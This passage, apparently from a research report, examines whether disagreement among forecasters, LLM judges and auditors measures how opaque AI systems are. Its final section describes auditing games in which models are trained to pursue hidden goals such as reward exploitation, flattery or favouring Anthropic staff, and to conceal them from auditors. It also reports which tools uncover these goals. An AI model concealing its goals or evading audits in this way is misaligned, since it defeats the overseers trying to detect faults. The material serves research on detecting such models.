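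Neither method is clearly at fault, but the share-trading results are worrying because banks already held many of their bad mortgage assets in early 2007, when their shares still traded like those of other firms. The sharp rise in measured opacity may partly reflect outsiders discovering how little they knew. Rating agencies similarly agreed more about mortgage securities before the crisis than during it.

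### When disagreement goes with better forecasts

Outside banking, there is fairly good evidence that analysts disagree more when a company's future is uncertain. Barron and Stuerke (1998), in *Dispersion in Analysts’ Earnings Forecasts as a Measure of Uncertainty*, measured the dispersion of forecasts just after companies announced their earnings. When dispersion was high, analysts were more likely to update their forecasts, and the share price moved more around the next announcement. These results suggest that people lacked information they wanted. The links were clearest when they removed forecasts that might be out of date. Old forecasts can create disagreement between analysts who would agree if they had all seen the latest news.

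Kawabata and Senga (2024), in *Forecast Dispersion and Forecast Errors across Firms and Time*, found that dispersion and errors rose together among Japanese companies between 1985 and 2023. They take this as a sign that dispersion reflects real uncertainty more than differences of opinion. Their measures may make the link look stronger than it is. They divide the spread of forecasts by the size of the middle forecast, and their measure of error also depends on the ratio of actual to forecast earnings. If three analysts expect 9, 10 and 11 yen a share, dispersion is 0.1, but if they expect 0, 1 and 2 yen, it is 1, although the forecasts are just as far apart. A company close to breaking even will therefore tend to score high on both measures.

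Kawabata and Senga also offer a model in which disagreement equals V²/σ², where V is each analyst's uncertainty and σ² is the variance of the noise in the analyst's private information. They conclude that disagreement rises with uncertainty, which is true if the uncertainty comes from volatile earnings. If it comes from worse private information, σ² rises as well, and disagreement first rises and then falls, as it does in the model of Barron, Kim and colleagues.

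Drake, Moon and Warren, in *Classifying Forecasts*, provide evidence that high disagreement can be a good sign. They started with 148 pieces of public information that an analyst might use, such as a company's accounts, its recent share price and other analysts' forecasts. They reduced these to 12, and a computer program sorted forecast revisions into five types by how much weight each seemed to give them:

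- "Quant" forecasts rely more on the company's accounts.
- "Herder" forecasts move towards other analysts' views.
- "Contrarian" forecasts move away from them.
- "Independent" forecasts give little weight to any public information.
- "Sundry" forecasts have no clear pattern.

Analysts disagreed more about companies that had more types of forecast, but their average forecast was also more accurate. For a typical company, adding a forecast of a new type improved accuracy by 44 percent more than adding one of a type it already had. Adding an independent forecast helped four times as much as adding a quant one. Companies with more varied forecasts also had smaller increases in trading costs and volatility when they announced earnings, which suggests that investors were better informed beforehand.

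The types describe forecasts rather than analysts. Among analysts who covered three companies in a quarter, only 6.7 percent used the same type for all three. The study did not assign analysts at random, so well-understood companies may also attract more kinds of forecast. Still, its results are what the theory predicts if different methods tend to make different mistakes.

The choice of panel can therefore reverse how an AI opacity index ranks two systems. If three institutes test one model with similar question sets, and three others study a second model by questioning it, inspecting its weights and watching it work, the second panel may disagree more even though it knows more about its model.

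### Disagreement and uncertainty about the economy

Economic forecasters have an additional source of error, because something can happen after they make their forecasts. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, divide each forecaster's error into a part that is particular to the forecaster and a part caused by shocks that affect everyone. They show that

forecast uncertainty = disagreement + expected variance of the common shocks

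Suppose three forecasters expect inflation of 2, 2.5 and 3 percent next year. The variance of their forecasts is 0.25. If common shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, typically move inflation by 1 point, they add a variance of 1, and disagreement is only 20 percent of the total uncertainty of 1.25. With a month of the year left, those shocks might typically move inflation by only 0.2 points, which adds 0.04. The same disagreement would then be 86 percent of the total.

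Disagreement should therefore work best as a measure of uncertainty over short periods and in calm times. Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give a probability for each range of possible outcomes as well as a single best guess. The spread of a forecaster's probabilities across these ranges shows how uncertain the forecaster claims to be, so researchers can compare it directly with the disagreement among the best guesses.

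Such comparisons have produced mixed results. Zarnowitz and Lambros, in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1987), found that disagreement tended to be lower than the uncertainty forecasters reported. Giordani and Söderlind, in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty* (2003), were more positive about using disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty, but also found that forecasters underestimated how uncertain inflation was. Rich and Tracy, in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (2021), found almost no useful relationship between disagreement and uncertainty in European forecasts, in calm or volatile times. This is hard to reconcile with Lahiri and Sheng's explanation, which predicts a closer link when the economy is stable.

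The formula looks like V = C + D, but the common part has a different meaning here. In the earlier model, evaluators could share an error because they had all read the same misleading report, and better access could correct it. Here the shared error comes from events that have not happened yet, such as an oil shock, which no inspection would reveal. Forecasts of AI in 2040 involve a lot of this uncertainty about future events, so they are a poor guide to how opaque any present system is.

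### A panel of AI forecasters

The most detailed evidence on AI forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). LEAP also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Panellists receive background facts for each question, and those who forecast more accurately earn more.

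The experts disagree a lot. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10 percent. The experts' professions don't explain the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups of experts across forecasts, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. The groups are small, so the tests could have missed modest differences.

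For many questions, panellists give a low, a middle and a high estimate. The researchers fit a probability curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. The variance of the combined curve has two parts, the average uncertainty within each forecaster's curve and the disagreement between forecasters. For experts, 49 percent of the variance came from individual uncertainty and 51 percent from disagreement. For the public, the figures were 37 and 63 percent.

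These numbers are difficult to explain by missing information alone. In the model of Barron, Kim and colleagues, disagreement divided by a rational forecaster's own uncertainty is

D/V = s/(h + s)

This is the share of each forecaster's information that is private, so it can't be more than 1, but the LEAP figures are 1.04 (51/49) for experts and 1.7 (63/37) for the public. Byard's estimates for stock analysts were between 0.2 and 0.56.

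The experts follow the same published research and receive the same background facts, but the model could be right only if they shared no information at all. More plausibly, they draw different conclusions from the same evidence, are too sure of their own forecasts, or both. The calculation is rough, because the 51 percent is an average over many questions and each curve rests on only three estimates. But it suggests that this panel's disagreement is not a simple measure of what its members don't know.

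Some of the disagreement may also come from the wording of questions. One LEAP question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report and announcement after readers pointed this out.

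### Forecasts that events have tested

Some LEAP forecasts can already be checked against results. In late 2025, the median expert thought the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. Here the disagreement did give a warning that progress could be faster than the median forecast, since a quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60 percent by 2030.

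*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Panellists predicted the longest software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. The three groups had almost the same median, and all had apparently expected slower progress.

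In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

On the 2030 question, the share of the experts' average squared error that comes from disagreement depends heavily on the outcome. A quarter of experts gave 10 percent or less and a quarter gave 50 percent or more. If their answers roughly followed a bell curve, the standard deviation was about 30 percentage points and the variance about 0.09. The median of 20 percent can serve as an approximate average forecast. If the answer is yes, that forecast's squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and disagreement accounts for only about an eighth of the total of 0.73. If the answer is no, the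 forecast's squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, and disagreement accounts for about 70 percent of the total of 0.13.

One event happening can't prove that 20 percent was a bad forecast, since a fifth of all events with that probability should happen. Estimating the forecasters' shared error requires many resolved questions, and the first to resolve are a biased sample. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low as soon as an AI system exceeds it, but it can't prove too high until 2030 arrives. Early results will therefore make forecasters look too cautious, even if they are right on average. An earlier study by the institute does provide some evidence of real caution, since both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests.

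The official answer to the Millennium question may also differ from the one most people would expect from its wording, because at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize. Many panellists who gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 cited this rule, so some of them may have doubted the speed of the prize committee more than the ability of AI. Others disagreed about how much help counts as "substantial", and neither disagreement was about AI systems.

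### Worldview or missing information

Forecasters' disagreement could still be evidence of opacity if it arose mainly because they lacked facts about particular AI systems. The panellists' written reasons suggest that missing facts explain only some of the disagreement. On the Millennium question, those with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, while those with low forecasts generally ignored or dismissed it. Only people inside the company could check that claim, so this part of the disagreement came from limited access. But panellists also drew opposite conclusions from public facts. Some saw AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign that AI would soon solve harder problems, and others thought that school competitions had little to do with research.

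If private knowledge of AI systems mattered a great deal, industry experts might be expected to forecast differently, but in LEAP they did not. Few of them may work on the most advanced models, or they may have kept what they knew out of their answers.

The institute's earlier work is a more direct test. In its 2022 tournament, published in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*, experts and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. The median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The two groups began with median estimates of about 25 percent and 0.1 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and again hardly converged.

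The follow-up also looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides together. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. A thorough evaluation of an AI system could answer this sort of question, but the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. They were a small group chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the figure is probably lower than it would be for experts in general.

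Test results seem to matter more when the question is closer to what the tests measure. METR (2025) reports a study that asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that growth in the computing resources behind AI, adjusted for better methods, would become three times as fast. Their answers moved somewhat closer together, to medians of 20.5 and 18 percent, when they were told to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. They would have learned little from results on day-long tasks, because many already expected AI to outperform people on those by 2027.

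Forecasts of AI's effects also depend on things outside the AI system. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey in which economists disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from the same AI abilities. They disagreed less about how fast those abilities would arrive. Similarly, the median LEAP expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster explains his low estimate by the time needed to deal with regulators city by city. In an index built on such forecasts, doubts about city governments would count as opacity in the cars, much as doubts about bailouts may have counted as opacity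 in the banks when split bond ratings were the measure.

Panellists' general outlook also changes slowly. LEAP asked them in mid-2025 and again nine months later to forecast AI's impact on society, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Although several new AI models came out in between, the average expert's forecast rose by only 0.2 points, and 74 percent of the panellists stayed within one point of their earlier answer. One point is a large step on this scale, so some of those panellists may have changed their minds more than the figure suggests.

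Forecasts about a named model's results on a specific test would avoid many of these problems. They depend less on worldview, regulators and distant events, and they can be checked within months. Forecasters would still share some errors, but researchers could measure those errors by comparing the forecasts with the results.

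## Experiments in which several judges grade the same AI outputs

Judges grading a chatbot's answer can read all of it, unlike forecasters, who have to guess what AI systems will do years from now. Experiments in which several judges grade the same answers therefore show how much evaluators disagree even when they can see everything they are grading. This disagreement is large, and an index of opacity would have to allow for it.

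### Unclear rules

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* used three AI judges to apply OpenAI's rules to 5,000 answers. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of the answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5 percent, and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5 percent. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges), was 0.42.

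Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. Claude and o3 gave different verdicts on 32.5 percent of the answers. Since Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more than o3, it must have been the harsher judge on about 22.5 percent of all answers, and o3 on about 10 percent. Gemini and o3 flagged almost the same share but still disagreed on 23 percent.

The researchers concluded that most disputes came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights. In one case, a model declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis. Gemini accepted the refusal because the rules let an assistant push back on requests that go against the user's interests, but Claude objected because the rules also let users transform material they own. In another case, o3 flagged an explanation of how banks assess loans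 for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted it because it was clearly educational. The team designed its questions to set one value against another, so judges would probably disagree less about everyday requests.

The stress test didn't vary the rules, so it can't prove that their wording caused the disputes. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) comes closer. It used 37,286 decisions that a moderation model had proposed for posts on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. A second model checked each decision against three versions of the forum's rules and assessed whether each version could also justify the opposite decision.

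| Version of the rules | Opposite decision also justifiable | Decision not justifiable at all |
|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 18.2% | 2.6% |
| Headings and short descriptions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full text with exceptions and examples | 7.4% | 1.9% |

The posts and decisions were identical each time, so fuller rules alone removed more than half of the ambiguity. This result reflects one model's assessments of ambiguity rather than disagreement among several judges, but judges seem unlikely to disagree less often when the rules support both sides.

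### Weak judges and rival standards

The definition of opacity refers to competent outsiders, and many automated judges are not competent. *PrivacyEvalClaw* traced disputes about leaked private information to missing skills and rival definitions of a leak. It also compared its evaluators with human labels on 350 answers. People found a leak in 218 of them, so a program that always answered "leak" would have matched the human labels 62 percent of the time. A majority vote of 12 guard models, programs trained to spot unsafe content, matched them only 51 percent of the time. A majority vote of five LLM judges matched them 70 percent of the time, and the best single judge 80 percent. Replacing the weak judges would change the measured disagreement without making any answer easier to understand.

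Experts don't always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales without knowing which of four AI models had written it.

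The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which here is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. With all the scales pooled, about 27 percent of the variation came from the answers and the rest from the raters.

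The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the answers a 2 on this scale, and said in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to say it was an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. The two disagreed about whether an answer needed a disclaimer, though both could see whether it had one.

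Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. With only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, the study can't show whether the scores reflect schools of thought or personal habits, and people can come up with principled reasons for their scores afterwards. The psychiatrists also showed a halo effect like the one among ESG raters, with a correlation of 0.91 between their scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm. But the disagreement was not limited to these three people. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and that their ratings were almost evenly split.

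The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. A typical score for these answers was about 0.6 points from the average of the three, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists differed in how much risk they would tolerate and how directive they wanted a chatbot to be. An index of opacity that ignored these differences would make a chatbot look more opaque when the subject was suicide, although its answers were just as easy to read.

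### When more than one rating is correct

Sometimes a rater thinks two ratings would both be reasonable but has to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. They point out that recorded ratings mix real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention and the way people choose when either option would do.

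Suppose 30 percent of raters call an answer toxic. Those raters may consider only "toxic" reasonable, while the other 70 percent consider only "not toxic" reasonable. Or 40 percent of raters may accept only "not toxic", while 60 percent think either rating is fine and half of them happen to pick "toxic". The recorded ratings are the same in both cases, but in the second case every rater would accept "not toxic", so the raters don't really disagree. Asking people to mark every rating they find reasonable would distinguish the two cases.

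Ignoring indeterminacy can also lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The model that looked best under the usual method, which assumes each comment has one correct rating, performed 34 percent worse than the model they chose after allowing for several correct ratings.

### Judges that contradict themselves

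An LLM judge may give a different verdict when it grades the same answer again, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three models grade the same material three times with identical instructions. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations, the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases. The judges' verdicts varied less when they only had to say whether a summary was consistent with its source.

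In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between the questions accounted for 55.3 percent of the variation in scores, and the judges' own inconsistency for the other 44.7 percent. Newer and larger judges may well be more consistent, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the newest model they tested was usually the most consistent.

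A judge's inconsistency with itself can be enough to make a panel disagree. Two judges with the same tendencies will disagree as often as either disagrees with itself. Turning off the randomness makes a judge repeatable but not more accurate. On the summary task, Qwen's accuracy was 79.2 percent without randomness and averaged 79.4 percent with it, while a majority vote over three random runs reached 80.6 percent.

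O'Herlihy and Català argue that unstable verdicts come more from unclear rules than from randomness. They ran their checking model 1,000 times on each of 100 disputed moderation cases, half of them chosen because the model's verdicts tended to flip. That half remained about one and a half times as unstable as the other half even when the researchers increased the randomness setting tenfold. This shows that some cases are persistently hard for the model, but the cause could be a confusing post as easily as a vague rule. Repeating the runs under each of the three versions of the rules would be a better test.

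### How many raters an answer needs

Most AI benchmarks use one to five human raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report Google research suggesting that this is often too few. The researchers simulated thousands of ways to divide a rating budget, using real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensive language. Reliable results often required more than ten raters per item. Adding items helped more than adding raters when the aim was only to compare a model with the majority view, but capturing the range of opinion, as a disagreement index must, required more raters per item.

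The number of ratings needed per item can be much higher than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between two models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number rose when the simulation accounted for raters' habits across items, from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxic comments.

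These studies ask how many ratings it takes to compare two models, but measuring disagreement itself is also demanding. If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical error in a variance estimated from k raters, as a fraction of the true variance, is

√(2 / (k − 1))

The error in estimating how much raters disagree is 100 percent with three raters, 47 percent with ten and 14 percent with 100. Averaging over 200 independent answers would reduce the error with three raters to about 7 percent. That would precisely estimate how much those three people disagree, but a different three might disagree far more or less. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmark scores. When particular judges favour particular systems, only adding judges, not questions, reduces the resulting variance.

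### Agreement that is too high

Adding LLM judges is cheap, but they share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reported that when two models both erred on a HELM question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. It is more worrying that accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

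When an LLM judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it grades, the judge marks that answer correct. In the same study, judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They underrated more accurate models because they could not recognise correct answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a score for measuring similarity between models. It has the same form as kappa, but chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the questions and both wrong on 4 percent. When both were wrong, they would pick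 the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, bringing chance agreement to 65.3 percent. If the models actually agree on 80 percent of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also accounts for the models' confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models, and each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after the team controlled for accuracy. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable.

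This favouritism could raise or lower disagreement. If two judges on a panel resemble a system and two do not, they may disagree about its answers even if the system is transparent. If all the judges resemble the system, they may all wrongly agree that it is good.

More recent judges also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models barely changed the correlation among the leading models on this test.

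The effect on a disagreement index can be large. When there are only two options, two judges disagree if exactly one of them is wrong. If both have accuracy a and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens on a share of items equal to

2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

For the three leading models, which had an accuracy of 92 percent and an error correlation of 0.56, the expected disagreement between two judges is about 6 percent. The study also tested five smaller judges on the same 400 pairs of answers. Their accuracy was 66 percent and their error correlation 0.20, so their expected disagreement is about 36 percent. Measured by disagreement, the same answers would therefore look more than five times as opaque with the smaller judges. If the leading models' errors were independent, their disagreement would be about 15 percent, so shared mistakes reduce it by more than half.

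Counting every vote as separate evidence can also mislead researchers. In simulated comparisons of two sets of answers, with ten smaller judges and 100 questions of one type, this method showed a significant difference 79 percent of the time. Treating each question as a single observation showed a significant difference only 52 percent of the time.

A more varied panel helps somewhat. Adding the five smaller judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was still more accurate than that of all eleven judges. Using a different kind of automated judge does not always prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.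 Possible causes include shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions and a reluctance to give top marks, but the data could not show which were responsible.

### How much disagreement belongs to the evaluated system

Disagreement can indicate a system's opacity only if it changes with the system while the judges and questions stay the same. Often very little of the variation in scores comes from differences in what is being scored. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models rated the same call transcripts. Differences between the calls accounted for 13 percent of the variation in integrity scores and 4 percent of the variation in scores for specific language.

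Averaging over many questions can increase the judges' share of the variance in scores. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that constant differences in judges' strictness accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in overall scores on a popular chatbot test in its default set-up. Even small differences between judges can produce such a large share. Suppose each answer adds a random variance of 1 and the choice of judge adds 0.2. Averaging over 80 questions shrinks the random variance to 1/80, or 0.0125, but leaves the judge variance at 0.2, which is 94 percent of the total.

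The psychiatrists disagreed by nearly the same amount about every AI model's answers. A typical score was 0.546 points from the average for Grok-4's answers and 0.502 points for Llama 3.2's, with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet in between. Even if opacity caused the whole gap between Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, it would explain only 8 percent of the disagreement about Grok-4's answers.

The order also depended on the scale. On the boundaries scale, GPT-5's answers caused the most disagreement (0.92, against 0.76 for Grok). Since one psychiatrist gave almost every answer a 2 on that scale, this may only mean that the other two thought GPT-5 handled boundaries well.

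Disagreement varied much more by system in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026). The researchers gave nine AI models 200 moral dilemmas and questioned each model about its reasoning. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each defence failed on any of several criteria. The judges agreed on 89.6 percent of the defences, but their disagreements were concentrated on two models. The kappas in the table are rough estimates calculated from the other two columns.

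| Evaluated model | Judges disagreed | Failure rate | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0% | 3.3% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.3% | 4.3% | 0.85 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3% | 10.3% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.3% | 11.3% | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 4.5% | 12.8% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.0% | 54.8% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 | 30.3% | 50.6% | 0.39 |

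Claude and Llama failed about half the time, which left the judges the most room to disagree by chance. This explains some of the pattern but not all of it, because kappa, which corrects for chance, is also about half as high for these two models as for most others.

Much of the remaining disagreement about Llama may come from a software fault, as the model often ignored the required answer format and the judges received its reasoning and answer jumbled together. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that the disagreement about Claude may have arisen because Claude was one of its own judges. That explanation seems insufficient, because GPT-5.4 also judged itself, and the two judges disagreed about only one of GPT-5.4's roughly 200 defences. Claude's leniency toward itself is also unlikely to be the reason, since on the criterion Claude failed most often, GPT-5.4 failed Claude about as often as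 Claude failed itself.

A more likely explanation is that Claude hedged more. About 35 percent of its defences contained phrases such as "I think" or "unclear", compared with 17 percent for the other models. The scoring rules didn't distinguish a sensible qualification from an evasive one, so the judges had to decide for themselves. If so, the disagreement did reveal something about Claude, but anyone could have seen it by reading the answers. Correcting the format fault and using judges from unrelated companies would show whether any of the difference remains.

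In the same table, low disagreement did not always mean that a model's reasoning was visible. The judges disagreed less about GPT-5.4 than about any other model except Qwen, although it was the only one of the nine whose reasoning outsiders could not read even in summary. Its reasoning was available only in encrypted form, so the judges could assess only the justification it gave afterwards.

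## Experiments in which several auditors or explanation methods examine the same model

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden flaw into a model, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can check whether the auditors' verdicts are correct as well as whether they agree. So far, these games come closest to directly testing whether disagreement measures opacity.

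### Four teams and one hidden objective

In the best-known auditing game, which Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, the model's goal was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. The organisers also trained it to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the goal.

Three teams succeeded and one failed, so three of the six possible pairs disagree, a split share of 50 percent. All four teams examined the same model, so the difference in their results must come from their access, methods, skill or luck, not from the model's opacity. Judging whether 50 percent is high would require the same teams' results on a second model. Four results also give little information about how hard the model was. If three of four teams succeed, the true success rate for such teams could plausibly be anywhere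 from 19 to 99 percent.

The same people cannot usefully repeat the auditing game, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses AI agents instead, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. At that rate, two agents with the same tools and starting point would disagree about 23 percent of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87) by chance alone. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent.

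Access mattered in this game. Anthropic found that the agents' key tools were a search through the model's training data and interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity. Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents, so their success rates may not carry over to other models.

### One model, several levels of disagreement

Sheshadri and colleagues built a collection of auditing games. They gave each copy of the language model Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations showing it. The team then trained the copies not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. With four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, the team produced 56 models in total.

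An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Averaged over the tools, 51.3 percent of runs succeeded on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The rate was 22.2 percent on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

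The results for one of the easier models show how disagreement changes as auditors improve. This model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. The last column of the table is calculated from the success counts. For example, with eight successes and eight failures, 64 of the 120 possible pairs of runs disagree.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour | Pairs of runs that disagree |
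|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 1 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into labelled features | 8 of 16 | 53% |
| Activation oracles, which describe internal activity in words | 14 of 16 | 23% |
| Batches of answers whose first words the investigator's side supplies | 15 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 15 of 16 | 12.5% |

Investigators with no extra tools nearly always missed the behaviour, and investigators with the best tools nearly always found it, yet disagreement was 12.5 percent in both cases. Disagreement was highest with the tool that worked half the time. The model of Barron and colleagues has the same rise and fall in disagreement, but these results come from actual audits, with the audited model and the investigator held constant.

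The hump in disagreement also affects comparisons between models. Disagreement is near its peak when auditors succeed about half the time, and lower when they succeed 22 percent of the time. Unless success rates vary a lot within each group, auditors will disagree less about the hardest models than about the easiest.

A measure that compared auditors' guesses might do better than one that recorded only success or failure. Fifteen runs that all missed a behaviour could have named many different wrong ones, and comparing them would reveal the confusion. But auditors can also share a false lead. Some investigators could read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in many conversations. Those who read them questioned the model only about a third as often as investigators without the tool. Half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation,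 which the others almost never raised.

### Access to the inside of a model

In the AuditBench experiments, the three most successful tools all worked without access to the model's internal activity. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and the best of them raised the success rate from 35.5 percent with chat alone to 58.0 percent. With one tool that steered the model's internal activity towards honesty, the rate fell to 22.3 percent, partly because models reported faults they didn't have. The choice of tool therefore affected the success rate at least as much as the type of model did.

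Investigators found some behaviours only by using a particular method. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. Investigators rarely noticed this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools for inspecting its internals helped. But when they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Following this clue, the investigators found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

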